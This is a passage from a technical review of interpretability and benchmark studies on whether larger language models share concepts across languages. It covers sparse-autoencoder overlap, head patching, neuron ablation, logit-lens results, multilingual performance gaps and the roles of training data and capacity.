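| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

One could report the same measurements as a 17% rise or a 20% fall. The 20% fall is the better measure of shared meaning because it accounts for activity that any two texts have in common, whether or not they are translations of each other. But the differences are small, and three models are too few to establish a downward trend.

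The makers of Qwen have also released autoencoders for seven of their models, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The larger models have larger dictionaries, with 32,000 features for Qwen3-1.7B and 64,000 for Qwen3-8B, so researchers who use them to compare model sizes will face the same problem as with Claude.

### Larger differences between families

The other three models in Bogdanov and Huang's study have between 3 and 4 billion parameters, about as many as Qwen3-4B, but their results differ widely. Gemma-3-4B shared 87–96% of its active features between languages, Phi-3-mini 1–17%, and Llama-3.2-3B 4–6%. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale.

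These results show that model family can matter far more than the difference between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The effect cannot be attributed specifically to architecture, because the families were also trained on different data and each family except Qwen is represented by only one model. The amount of data used to train the autoencoders also differed. Llama-3.2-3B solved only 60 problems in all six languages, so its autoencoders were trained on 0.8 million hidden states, compared with 5.4 million for Qwen3-4B.

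Gemma's high figure is also weaker evidence of shared concepts than it appears. To test whether shared features have the same function in each language, Bogdanov and Huang took the features' activations from a solution in one language, inserted them into the model's run on a solution in another, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed. If the features represented the problem, activations from a different problem should have changed the prediction more than activations from the same one. In the Gemma layer they tested, activations from a different problem changed it slightly less, so most of these features were active whatever the problem was. Across all layers, even inserting activations from the same problem changed Gemma's most likely next token about a third of the time.

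The same study shows that the result can change a lot with the autoencoder, even when the model stays the same. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second autoencoder with an added objective that rewards similar features for hidden states from the same problem, whatever the language. The shared fraction rose from 13–51% to 24–69% in Qwen3-4B, and from 1–17% to 9–39% in Phi-3-mini. But the new features were easier to exchange between languages in only 39 of the 78 layers tested, so a higher overlap did not reliably mean that the shared features were interchangeable.

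Published autoencoders also differ in quality. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found that Gemma Scope 2 reconstructs 90–96% of the hidden state at the layers it studied, compared with 45–73% for the Qwen-Scope autoencoders of Qwen3.5-9B and 26–55% for Llama Scope. This makes it hard to interpret Karne's finding that the overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B but only 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama may share fewer features between the scripts, or its autoencoder may miss many of the features it shares. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, changing sparse features worked in Gemma but not in Qwen, while copying whole hidden states gave consistent results in all three families.

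### Which attention heads choose the verb ending

Methods that don't use a feature dictionary avoid this problem. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use the same attention heads to match a verb to its subject across 29 languages. Attention heads are the parallel units within each layer's attention step.

In Spanish, for example, "meter" (to put) becomes "meto" after "yo" (I) and "metes" after "tú" (you). The researchers gave the model a prompt that asks for the present tense of this verb, once with "tú" (the clean prompt) and once with "yo" (the corrupted prompt). Both forms begin with the token "met", so the model only has to choose between "es" and "o". Let $\Delta$ be the score of "es" minus the score of "o". The researchers ran the corrupted prompt again, replaced the output of a single head with its output from the clean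 run, and calculated how much of the difference this restored:

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run, and 1 after the replacement. The head then restores 5 of the 10 lost points, so $M$ is 0.5. Computing $M$ for every head gives a map of the heads that matter in Spanish. The researchers made such a map for each language and each change of subject, then correlated the maps of different languages within the same model.

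Across six models, the average correlation between languages that change their verbs in this way was 0.59. By a related measure, these languages had much less in common with Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs stay the same in the tested cases. English was in between, but was more similar to the first group in the third person singular, where "speak" becomes "speaks". How much languages share here depends on whether they require the same grammatical operation. This may be why Gidi and colleagues found a good deal of shared grammar, while Harrasse and colleagues found that the mechanisms for determiners stayed largely separate.

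To test the effect of size, Gidi and colleagues used a smaller set of 16 languages and compared five BLOOM models (560 million to 7.1 billion parameters), two Gemma 2 models (2B and 9B) and three Qwen2 models (0.5B, 1.5B and 7B). They found that circuit similarity rose with size in some families but flattened or changed only modestly in others. A model's accuracy in a language did not explain how similar its circuits were either.

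The selection of prompts may hide part of any effect of model size. The researchers included only verbs that a model conjugated correctly, and excluded a language if too few prompts remained. This makes the comparison fairer, since nobody can locate the circuit for a task that the model fails. But if larger models extend a circuit to languages that smaller models cannot conjugate at all, those languages would be missing from the smaller models' results, and a gain like the one for Serbian in Gemma 3 could go unnoticed.

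Two further tests varied a model's training while keeping its size fixed. Gidi and colleagues compared eight saved versions of the 1.7B BLOOM model, from 1,000 to 300,000 training steps, and found that similarity tended to increase with training. It rose early and then levelled off for some pairs of languages, and rose gradually for others. More training can therefore increase sharing without adding parameters. Further training to follow instructions, however, had no consistent effect in five pairs of models. That slightly weakens the suspicion that fine-tuning alone explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than a model with only pretraining, although verb endings are a narrow test.

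### Newer models and larger models

The most consistent increase comes from *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, in which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 20 open models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They count each row or column of a model's parameter matrices as a neuron. A neuron is related to a language if setting it to zero noticeably changes the model's internal output on every test sentence in that language. Neurons related to all six languages tested (Chinese, English, French, German, Swahili and Thai) are *shared*, and the rest are *exclusive*. The
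 term "exclusive" is misleading because it would include a neuron related to five of the six languages.

Counting shared neurons does not show how much they matter, so the researchers also switched off each group and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. For language $\ell$, the importance of shared neurons is the rise per shared neuron divided by the rise per exclusive neuron:

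$$\mathrm{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}} \,/\, |N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta \mathrm{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} \,/\, |N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

The *language-agnostic score* averages this over the languages and takes a logarithm:

$$\text{score} = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\ell} \mathrm{Imp}^{\ell}\right)$$

If shared and exclusive neurons matter equally, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Early models such as LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 series score around 1, which means a shared neuron matters about 1.7 times as much as an exclusive one. In the Qwen2.5 models, switching off shared neurons often does several orders of magnitude more damage than switching off exclusive ones.

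Chen and colleagues' test cannot establish their conclusion that shared neurons have come to support abstract thought. Some neurons may be necessary for processing any text, for instance because they keep the hidden states within a normal range. Removing them would ruin predictions in all six languages, so they would count as highly language-agnostic even if they didn't represent any concept. The score does show that newer models depend heavily on a small set of parameters, whatever the language.

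The study also provides more evidence about the effect of model generation than of size. The researchers grouped models of similar size from the same series, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Within each group, the proportion of shared neurons rose steadily from one generation to the next, and its correlation with scores on multilingual benchmarks averaged 0.92 across the groups. The parameter count hardly changes within a group, so something else must have caused the rise, such as more or better training data.

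One part of the study does hint at an effect of size. For a training experiment, the researchers chose Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B as examples of models with low, medium and high scores. The 8B model was released before the other two, so the order cannot be due to newer models scoring higher. But the researchers picked these three models to illustrate three score levels, and the study included no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

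*Beyond Language* (2026) shows how easily a difference between model generations can be mistaken for an effect of size. It tested whether models represent a concept in the same way when its form changes, including its language and notation. A classifier had to identify which of 18 concepts a hidden state represented when the concept appeared in a form the classifier had not been trained on. It was right 32.7% of the time for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, and 52.8% for Qwen2.5-3B. The paper suggests a qualitative shift between these two sizes, but GPT-2 is also years older and, as noted above, was trained almost entirely on English. Mistral-7B had the best result, 60.3%, ahead of the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes that the composition of the training data matters as well as size.

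### The size comparisons side by side

The comparisons within Gemma 3 and Qwen3 deserve the most weight, because they vary size within one generation and use the same method throughout. They make a large, general increase in sharing unlikely for these families, at least between languages that the smaller models already handle well. They do not directly contradict Anthropic's result, because they used single sentences or solutions to maths problems, while Anthropic used whole paragraphs. Nobody has yet applied Anthropic's exact measure to an open family at several sizes.

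| Study | Models | Measure | With increasing size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | Gemma 3 1B, 12B, 27B | Features active in both English and reworded Russian | Same pattern, no increase reported |
| Karne | Gemma 3 1B, 12B, 27B | Features for English and Russian that miss Serbian, in deep layers | Fewer misses: 54%, 33%, 26% |
| *One Language, Two Scripts* | Several, up to 27B | Overlap of paraphrases compared with unrelated sentences | Gap widens because unrelated sentences overlap less |
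| Bogdanov and Huang | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B | Features active in both languages during maths solutions | No clear change: 27% and 28% on average |
| *Beyond Linear Concepts* | Qwen3 4B, 8B, 32B | Shared activity beyond a baseline | Slight fall: 0.049, 0.043, 0.039 |
| Gidi and colleagues | Five BLOOM, two Gemma 2 and three Qwen2 models | Similarity of the heads that choose verb endings | Rises in some families, flattens or changes little in others |
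| Chen and colleagues | Llama 1B, 3B, 8B, from two releases | Language-agnostic score | Low, medium, high |
| *Beyond Language* | Different families, 1.6B to 8B | Recognising a concept in a new form | Rises, but the training data differ as well |

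## If larger models share more, why do their answers still differ between languages?

Even the largest current models answer better in some languages than in others, although a model that represents each concept once for all languages might be expected to answer equally well in all of them. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn offer an explanation that conflicts with Anthropic's finding. They argue that small models work mostly in a space shared between languages, while larger models move into a separate space for each language and so benefit less from what they learned in English.

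### Answer options in two languages

Lim and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three of Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion). The questions came from Belebele, which tests reading comprehension in 122 languages, mMMLU (general knowledge, 15 languages) and mHellaSwag (common sense, 10 languages). Each prompt lists the options in the language of the question and asks for a letter. At every fourth layer, the researchers used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the options' full text, both in the prompt's language and in English translation. They then compared the two:

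$$R_j = \log \frac{p_j(\text{options in the prompt's language})}{p_j(\text{options in English})}$$

When $R_j$ is zero, both versions are equally likely after layer $j$. If, hypothetically, the Swahili options had a probability of 0.02 per token and their English translations 0.08, $R_j$ would be log 0.25, or about −1.4, so the English version would be more likely after that layer.

In Gemma 2B and 9B and in Qwen 3B, the middle layers lean towards English and the last layers return to the prompt's language, much as in Llama-2. In Gemma 27B, the prompt's language leads from layer 22 onwards, about halfway through the network. The two larger Qwen models also move towards the prompt's language, but the larger of them does so later. The 7B model changes at layer 4 of 28, while the 32B model stays close to English until layer 40 of 64.

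The researchers also measured how far success in one language carries over to another. If $F_a$ is the set of questions that a model answers correctly in language $a$, the positive transfer from $a$ to $b$ is

$$\mathrm{tr}^{+}(a, b) = \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{|F_a|}$$

Qwen 3B answered 51.7% of the Belebele questions correctly, averaged over languages. Its average transfer, the share of questions answered correctly in one language that it also answered correctly in another, was 0.60. Transfer would be about 0.52 if success in the two languages were unrelated, so only about eight points reflect carry-over between languages. Larger models were more accurate, but their accuracy varied more between languages. Transfer and consistency, which measures how similarly a model ranks the options in two languages, improved little relative to the increase in model size.

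Models also tended to do worse in the languages where they moved furthest from English. In Qwen, the correlation between $R_j$ and consistency on Belebele weakened with size, from −0.4 in the 3B model to −0.2 in the 7B and zero in the 32B. On mHellaSwag it was −0.9 at all three sizes, though this was measured on only ten languages. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language, so they lose less by moving away from English.

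Tokenisation may explain part of this correlation. Tokenisers often split words in less common scripts into many small pieces. The pieces after the first few are easy to predict, which raises the average probability per token. Languages that a model handles poorly could therefore have a high $R_j$ for reasons unrelated to how the model computes the answer.

### Steering towards English

The researchers then tried to push models back towards English. For 50 questions, they subtracted the hidden state for the version in language $m$ from the hidden state for the English version, and averaged the differences:

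$$v_{m \to \text{en}} = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{q} \left( h(q_{\text{en}}) - h(q_m) \right)$$

They steered with this vector at the last token of new prompts. In Gemma 2B, accuracy peaked at a steering strength $\gamma$ between 2 and 3, and the answers agreed more often with the English ones. A negative $\gamma$, which pushes the state away from English, reduced accuracy considerably. Steering worked best in the middle layers. On Belebele, it helped most in Latin-script languages with low accuracy.

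Larger models gained less from steering. On two of the three question sets, steering could make Qwen 32B's answers more consistent with its English answers but less accurate. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models have less room for improvement, or that adding a single vector works less well on their more complex hidden states.

The gains in small models show that the lean towards English affects answers. Averaging over 50 questions removes most of what is specific to any one of them, so the vector mainly encodes the difference between two languages. It can help only if the hidden state already contains the content of the new question in a form that works when the language is set to English. The result therefore fits the separation of concept and language that Dumas and colleagues found, at least in small models.

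### Has the larger model left English or the shared space?

Lim and colleagues treat nearness to English as a sign that a model is using the shared space, but a larger model could compute with the same concepts in every language and still prepare the words of the prompt's language earlier. The prompts make this more likely because they contain the options in that language but not in English, so a model can make text in that language more probable by copying the options. If larger models are better at copying, $R_j$ would rise with size without any change in how they represent concepts.

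A second result doesn't depend on vocabulary and is harder to dismiss. The researchers plotted the hidden states for 50 Belebele questions along the directions in which the states varied most. In Gemma 9B, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In Gemma 27B, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then each language formed a tighter cluster. Qwen 3B and 32B differed in a similar way.

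Language therefore seems to account for more of the variation between hidden states in the larger models. This could mean that larger models share less between languages, but the plot shows only the largest differences. If the language-specific part of each hidden state grew while the shared part stayed the same, the languages would separate in the plot, but later layers could still detect the same concept in all of them.

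Feature counts don't show a large drop in sharing. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the overlap between languages with plenty of training text stayed about level or fell slightly as models grew. However, those are later models, and Belebele includes many languages with much less text.

Swapping concepts between languages would help to show whether a larger model only prepares its words earlier or has concepts that are more specific to each language. A researcher could copy a concept from a French prompt into a Swahili one at layer 30 of Gemma 27B, where the lens already favours the prompt's language. If the model has only prepared its words early, it should give the correct Swahili answer for the new concept about as often as Gemma 9B does. If the concept has become specific to French, the swap should fail more often than in Gemma 9B. None of these studies combined such swaps with the lens across a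 series of model sizes. The nearest evidence is that averaging a concept over several languages improved translation even in Llama-2 70B, which would be surprising if large models kept their languages entirely separate.

### When the answer is a number

Maths problems avoid the competition between native and English words, because the answer has the same digits in every language. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off at various points and made the models answer immediately, in 11 languages. If a model answers correctly before the answer has appeared in its written reasoning, it has probably worked it out internally.

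Let $a(r)$ be the model's accuracy when it sees a proportion $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ the proportion of those correct cases in which the answer has already appeared. The *latent reasoning score* is

$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\, dr$$

On school maths problems, allowing ten attempts at each answer, the scores were:

| Language | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
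| Average of the other ten | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Every language improved with size, and the average gap to English shrank from 0.12 to 0.08. But the score is lower when a model writes the answer early, and the 32B model did this more in English than the 7B model did. Without this penalty, accuracy averaged over all cut-off points was higher in English than in the other languages by 14 points for the 7B model, 9 for the 14B and 14 for the 32B. On much harder competition problems, scores were close to zero at every size, so the method is of little use for them.

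Some of the early answers come from memory. When Liu and colleagues changed one number in problems that the models had solved without any written reasoning, the models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time.

The researchers also used the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the correct number. The curves were very similar across languages within one model but differed between model sizes. In larger models, the correct answer became prominent in the intermediate layers. Liu and colleagues take this as a possible sign that larger models make better use of a shared conceptual space, which is nearly the opposite of what Lim and colleagues concluded from related models. Similar curves are only weak evidence of sharing, though, because a model could follow the same steps in a separate space for each language. The contrast between the two studies does show how much the lens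 result depends on whether the answer is a word or a number.

In the 32B model, hidden states for a problem were closer to those for its English version when the problem was in Chinese or Russian than when it was in Japanese or Telugu. For Thai, they were closer when the model solved the problem than when it did not, so English-like states may help the model solve Thai problems. For German, the similarity was high whether or not the answer was right, so it does not guarantee a correct answer and may partly reflect how the model processes reasoning text in general.

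### Performance gaps by size

Benchmarks can show whether larger models perform more equally across languages, though not how they represent concepts. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a test for AI agents from English into ten languages. The agents carry out requests on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. All seven agents in the main comparison did better in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

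The researchers also tested four Qwen-3.5 models. Three of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The English and other-language scores below follow from the published averages and gaps:

| Parameters | Active per token | English | Other ten languages | Gap in points | Others as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 18% | 10% | 8.1 | 55% |
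| 122 billion | 10 billion | 20% | 12% | 7.5 | 62% |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 28% | 17% | 10.4 | 62% |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 32% | 19% | 12.7 | 60% |

Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the gap between English and other languages does not close as models grow, whether the models are ranked by total or active parameters. Measured in points, the gap is widest in the largest model. But the other languages reach about 60% of the English score in the three strongest models, so relative performance hardly changes.

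Part of the gap comes from flaws in the tests. For Claude 4.7 Opus, the researchers attributed 55% of the gap to mistakes by the agent, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to grading errors. A faulty translation adds to the gap only if the model can solve the English original, so as a model gets better in English, more of these faults will add to the gap.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, took the opposite approach and collected exam questions written in 91 languages, which they then translated into English. To test the effect of size, they used only questions whose answers do not depend on a place, such as maths and physics, and fitted a regression to results from open models:

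$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2\, c + \beta_3\, c \log N + \text{group effects}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters relative to the average, and $c$ is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The group effects allow for differences between model families, languages and questions. The estimate for $\beta_2$ was −0.37, so models of average size did worse in the original language than in English. A positive $\beta_3$ would mean that this gap is smaller in larger models. The estimate was 0.08, with a 95% credible interval from −0.21 to 0.45.

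Romanou and colleagues correctly report no reliable evidence that the gap narrows, but this does not mean that it stays constant. If the logarithms are natural, the best estimate implies that a tenfold increase in size would close about half of the gap. The interval is also consistent with the gap closing completely or more than doubling.

The accuracies behind the main comparison look more favourable to size. On the same kind of question, English was ahead by:

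| Family | Gap in points, from smaller to larger models |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 9.2, 6.2, 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B, 14B, 32B) | 9.6, 8.7, 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 16.3, 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse (8B, 32B) | 16.5, 13.0 |
| Apertus (8B, 70B) | 9.2, 9.2 |

The gap narrowed in four of the five families. The regression also covered models with as few as 270 million parameters, which may do little better than guessing in any language. Their gap would then be small, which could hide a real improvement among larger models. The narrowing gap in Gemma 3 fits Karne's finding that features for English and Russian missed Serbian less often in the family's larger models.

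Gemma 2 shows the reverse. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, compared models in 17 languages on ten tasks, including coding, science questions and the use of software tools. They defined the gap as the average shortfall from the English score $s(\text{en})$:

$$\mathrm{GAP} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{\ell \neq \text{en}} \max\bigl(s(\text{en}) - s(\ell),\, 0\bigr)$$

In most families, the larger model had the smaller gap on only slightly more than half of the tasks. In Gemma 2, the 9B model had a smaller gap than the 27B on most tasks. This is consistent with Lim and colleagues' finding that Gemma 27B moved away from English earlier than Gemma 9B, but it does not show that one caused the other. Because Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 show opposite trends, size alone is unlikely to determine how evenly a model performs across languages.

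### How a shared concept can lead to unequal answers

Huang and colleagues point out that a task in any language requires understanding and writing that language as well as reasoning that is independent of it. In a simplified form, the probability of a correct answer in language $\ell$ is

$$P_\ell = r_\ell \cdot c \cdot w_\ell$$

where $r_\ell$ is the probability that the model recognises what the prompt means, $c$ the probability that the shared computation succeeds, and $w_\ell$ the probability that the model expresses the result correctly. Suppose that $r$ and $w$ are both 0.98 in English, and 0.7 and 0.8 in Swahili. If $c$ is 0.8, the model is right 77% of the time in English and 45% in Swahili. If a larger model raises $c$ to 0.95 and changes nothing else, the figures become 91% and 53%. The gap widens from 32 to 38 points even though the only improvement was in the part that both languages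 share.

The Qwen-3.5 results are similar, with a wider gap in points and a fairly steady ratio. A change in the gap is therefore not evidence of a change in how many concepts a model shares. The gap can grow without the model sharing fewer concepts, and better recognition or better writing would also shrink it.

A model may fail to activate a shared concept if it recognizes the input poorly. In Lim and colleagues' plots, Yoruba was among the last languages to join the others, and it stayed partly separate throughout the network. Translation can also remove information from an English sentence. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often omit equivalents of English articles and plural endings, and Caciolai and colleagues found that agents working in these languages sometimes acted on more items than the user intended. If a request doesn't specify one email or several, even a model with perfectly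 shared concepts has to guess.

A model can find the answer but fail to express it, as the small Llama-2 model did when it had to answer in Estonian. Among the agents, errors with quantities and categories were about as common in other languages as in English. The extra failures in other languages were mostly wrong numbers of actions and inadequate written replies, though a model can also reply poorly because it misunderstood the request. Weak output doesn't fully explain the gaps between languages, because they remain on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to give a letter.

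A model may also store a fact in a form that is easier to retrieve in one language than another. On questions about particular places in *INCLUDE-2.0*, the four commercial models did 4.3 to 9.7 points better in the original language than in English. Imperfect translation might account for some of this gap. On questions unrelated to any place, the gap ranged from −1.1 to 5.6 points, and subtracting it leaves each model with an advantage of about four to five points on the place questions. This suggests that some local knowledge is tied to the local language, unless the remaining gap arises because names and customs are harder to translate than maths. For example, a model could have a shared concept of a festival and still give its date correctly only when the question is in the language of the texts that mentioned it.

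Finally, a model may be able to answer in every language but less reliably in some. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that answers vary more from one attempt to the next outside the source language, and that this variation is a key cause of the gap. Combining several answers improved transfer between languages by up to 12 points. Claude 4.7 Opus shows a similar pattern as an agent. Its gap between English and other languages was 14.0 points on a single attempt. With three attempts, the gap was 9.1 points when at least one had to succeed and 17.5 points when all three had to.

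## Is size the cause, or training data and training length?

Chen and colleagues found more sharing between languages in newer models than in older ones with about the same number of parameters, so something other than size affects it. The main candidates are the amount of training text, its mix of languages, and how tokenisers split each script. Size may matter too, but researchers have reasons to expect that it could either increase or reduce sharing.

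### Why a larger model might share less, or more

Anthropic reported that languages share more concepts in larger models, whereas sharing should decline with size if its cause is a lack of space. With $n$ concepts and $L$ languages, a model needs $nL$ representations if it keeps a separate copy of each concept for each language, but only $n$ if it shares them, plus some way to connect each language's words to the shared concepts. A small model may not have enough parameters for the separate copies, while a large one does, so the large model would have less need to share.

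But a model has to learn a separate Swahili copy of a concept from Swahili text, and adding parameters doesn't add any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 1,000 passages to learn how a concept relates to others, but only 20 to learn that a word refers to a concept it already has. If a Swahili word occurs in 50 passages, the model can connect it to a shared concept but cannot learn a separate one, however large the model is. Languages with little training text therefore gain most from sharing concepts. Larger models may also be better at finding general regularities, including those that hold in many languages.

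Both arguments could be right about different languages. As a model grows, it might develop separate copies of concepts for languages with plenty of training text and still reuse concepts for the rest. That would fit the results for open models, where sharing between common languages stayed level or fell slightly while Serbian moved closer to English and Russian.

### A BERT with room for two languages

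Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested the capacity argument on small encoders. They trained them on an easy-to-read New Testament in English and in "Fake-English", which is the same text with a different number for every token. The two languages therefore have identical grammar and no vocabulary in common. The small model had fewer than a million parameters. The large one was twelve times as wide, like the standard BERT. The researchers scored each model by how often its vectors matched a word or sentence to its translation:

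| Model setup | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| The same, plus separate special tokens and no random words from the other language | 0.12 | 0.00 |

In the standard setup, the large model did worse than the small one only at matching words, and at layer 8 both matched sentences correctly 97% of the time. The difference is clearer in the second row, where the small model still connected the languages to some extent while the large one kept them separate.

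The large model had far more parameters relative to its training text than any practical model. It had roughly 88 million parameters for about 456,000 words, or nearly 200 parameters per word, whereas Llama-2 70B had about 29 training tokens per parameter. The large model also partly memorised its training text, since it predicted that text much better than the small model did but predicted new text worse. Dufter and Schütze doubt that anyone could easily build a model with too many parameters for 104 Wikipedias. Their experiment shows that spare capacity can keep languages separate within a model, but under conditions very different from those of today's large models.

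In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) tested which parts of an encoder two languages need to share. They trained eight-layer models on English and one other language, then trained them on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models averaged about 70% accuracy on the same task in French, Russian and Chinese. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered this average by only 1.1 points. Giving each language its own first three layers lowered it by 3.4 points, and giving each its own first six lowered it by 22.6. With six separate layers, accuracy in Chinese was 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

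The models with separate layers had more parameters in total but connected the languages less well. In an ordinary larger model, every language can use the extra parameters, so this result doesn't mean that larger models in general should share less across languages. Wu and colleagues suggest that representations of different languages have similar shapes, so a model can save capacity by aligning them.

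In 2020, another paper led by Conneau, on the encoder XLM-R, introduced the "curse of multilinguality", which means that a model with a fixed number of parameters gets worse as developers add languages. Dufter and Schütze take this as evidence that a multilingual model can be too small, and their own result as a sign that it can also be too large. However, the drop in performance is little evidence of how much languages share concepts, because a larger model could avoid it either by giving each language more space or by building better shared concepts.

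Later size comparisons, including those within Qwen3, have not found the steep decline in sharing that a simple capacity argument predicts.

### Changing the mix of languages

Harrasse and colleagues tested the effect of training data by training four 12-layer models, similar in design to GPT-2, on different mixes of languages. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. The 90% model was trained on only about 89 million tokens of each of these four languages. All the models used the same tokeniser, trained on equal amounts of each language, so that differences between models would come from the training mix.

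The researchers measured sharing with their entropy score, which runs from 0 (one language only) to 1 (all five equally). A feature that fires equally often in French and German only scores $\log 2 / \log 5 \approx 0.43$, and one that fires equally in four languages scores 0.86. For the main results, they calculated the score from the 100 passages on which each feature was most active. Counting every passage makes many features in the earliest layers look more multilingual, because they respond mainly to a single token but also fire occasionally on unrelated ones. They then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that fire often.

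In all four models, the average was highest in the middle layers. Another model, trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese but no English, produced the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't require English, and the English pivot cannot explain them in this model. The pattern also appeared in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that a shared space is a fundamental property of the architecture. But their smaller models, which have the same basic architecture, did not show the pattern:

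| | 12-layer models | 4-layer models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 178 million | 68 million |
| Training text | web pages | simple stories, translated into all five languages |
| Training tokens | 3.55 billion | 1.37 billion |
| Entropy score | rises in the middle layers | about the same in all layers |

Depth, which the researchers give as the explanation, is therefore only one of several differences between the models. Their observations about Arabic suggest one way it could matter. The tokeniser often splits Arabic words into meaningless fragments, such as "al-r", "ad" and "ar" for "al-radar" (the radar). Layers up to the third have to put such words back together before later layers can work with their meaning, so a 4-layer model would have few layers left for a separate shared stage. Training a 4-layer model on web text and a 12-layer model on stories would show whether depth or text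 is responsible.

The mix of languages had little effect on the overall curve, but it affected individual concepts. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the 90% English model failed, and its attribution graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most other languages. The 50% model, which was trained on five times as much Arabic, had this group. Adding the missing features to the 90% model made it answer correctly. More Arabic text had therefore extended an existing concept to Arabic, an effect that a researcher might otherwise attribute to a larger model.

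Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between English-specific features and features specific to other languages rises from 77% to 84% as the English share grows. This is hard to interpret because their definition, as published, cannot produce such high overlaps. They call a feature specific to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language, so a feature can be specific to two languages only if each accounts for exactly half of the passages.

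### More training at the same size

Checkpoints of a single model show how sharing changes during training while the model's size stays fixed. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) examined checkpoints of two BLOOM models, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and of a 257-million-parameter model they trained on 16 languages.

They first used a classifier to guess a text's language from a single hidden state. After the smaller BLOOM model had trained for 1,000 steps, the classifier did well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, the classifier's accuracy had dropped to 57% in the first layer, and it was also lower in the middle layers than in the last ones.

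The researchers then looked for neurons that respond to each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake". For each concept, they collected sentences with and without it and translated them into the other languages. They scored every neuron by how well its activity distinguished the two groups, and compared the scores between languages. After 1,000 training steps, a neuron's scores for the same concept in different languages were only weakly related. By step 100,000 the match was much closer, and after that it hardly changed. At the end of training, any two languages shared about a sixth of the 500 highest-scoring neurons for a concept, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. Most of the shared neurons were in the middle layers.

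To test whether these neurons affect what the model writes, Riemenschneider and Frank set the 500 best "earthquake" neurons, identified from Spanish text, to their typical values for that concept and had the model generate text without a prompt. At training step 10,000, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish, but at step 400,000 it did so mostly in English. The neurons had evidently come to represent the concept without fixing the language. Neurons identified from Swahili text never produced a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint, so the model was still more likely to write in languages with more training text.

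Riemenschneider and Frank explain this development by compression, meaning that a model first learns each language separately and then merges the copies because its capacity is limited. The timing fits, but capacity was constant throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that limited capacity caused the merging. The 7.1-billion-parameter model had almost 13 times the capacity of the smaller one and followed the same course. If limited capacity were the main cause, the larger model should have merged its concepts later or less completely. The researchers do not compare how much each model shared across languages, so capacity may still have had a smaller effect.

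Other studies also found that sharing grows during training. Gidi and colleagues saw this in the verb circuits of BLOOM. In Dufter and Schütze's encoders, the two languages became connected only after the models had almost stopped improving at predicting text. The large encoder took longer to connect them than the small one, so comparing the encoders too early would have exaggerated the effect of size.

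Training length matters for size comparisons because developers often give larger models more text. Suppose that sharing $S$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ as

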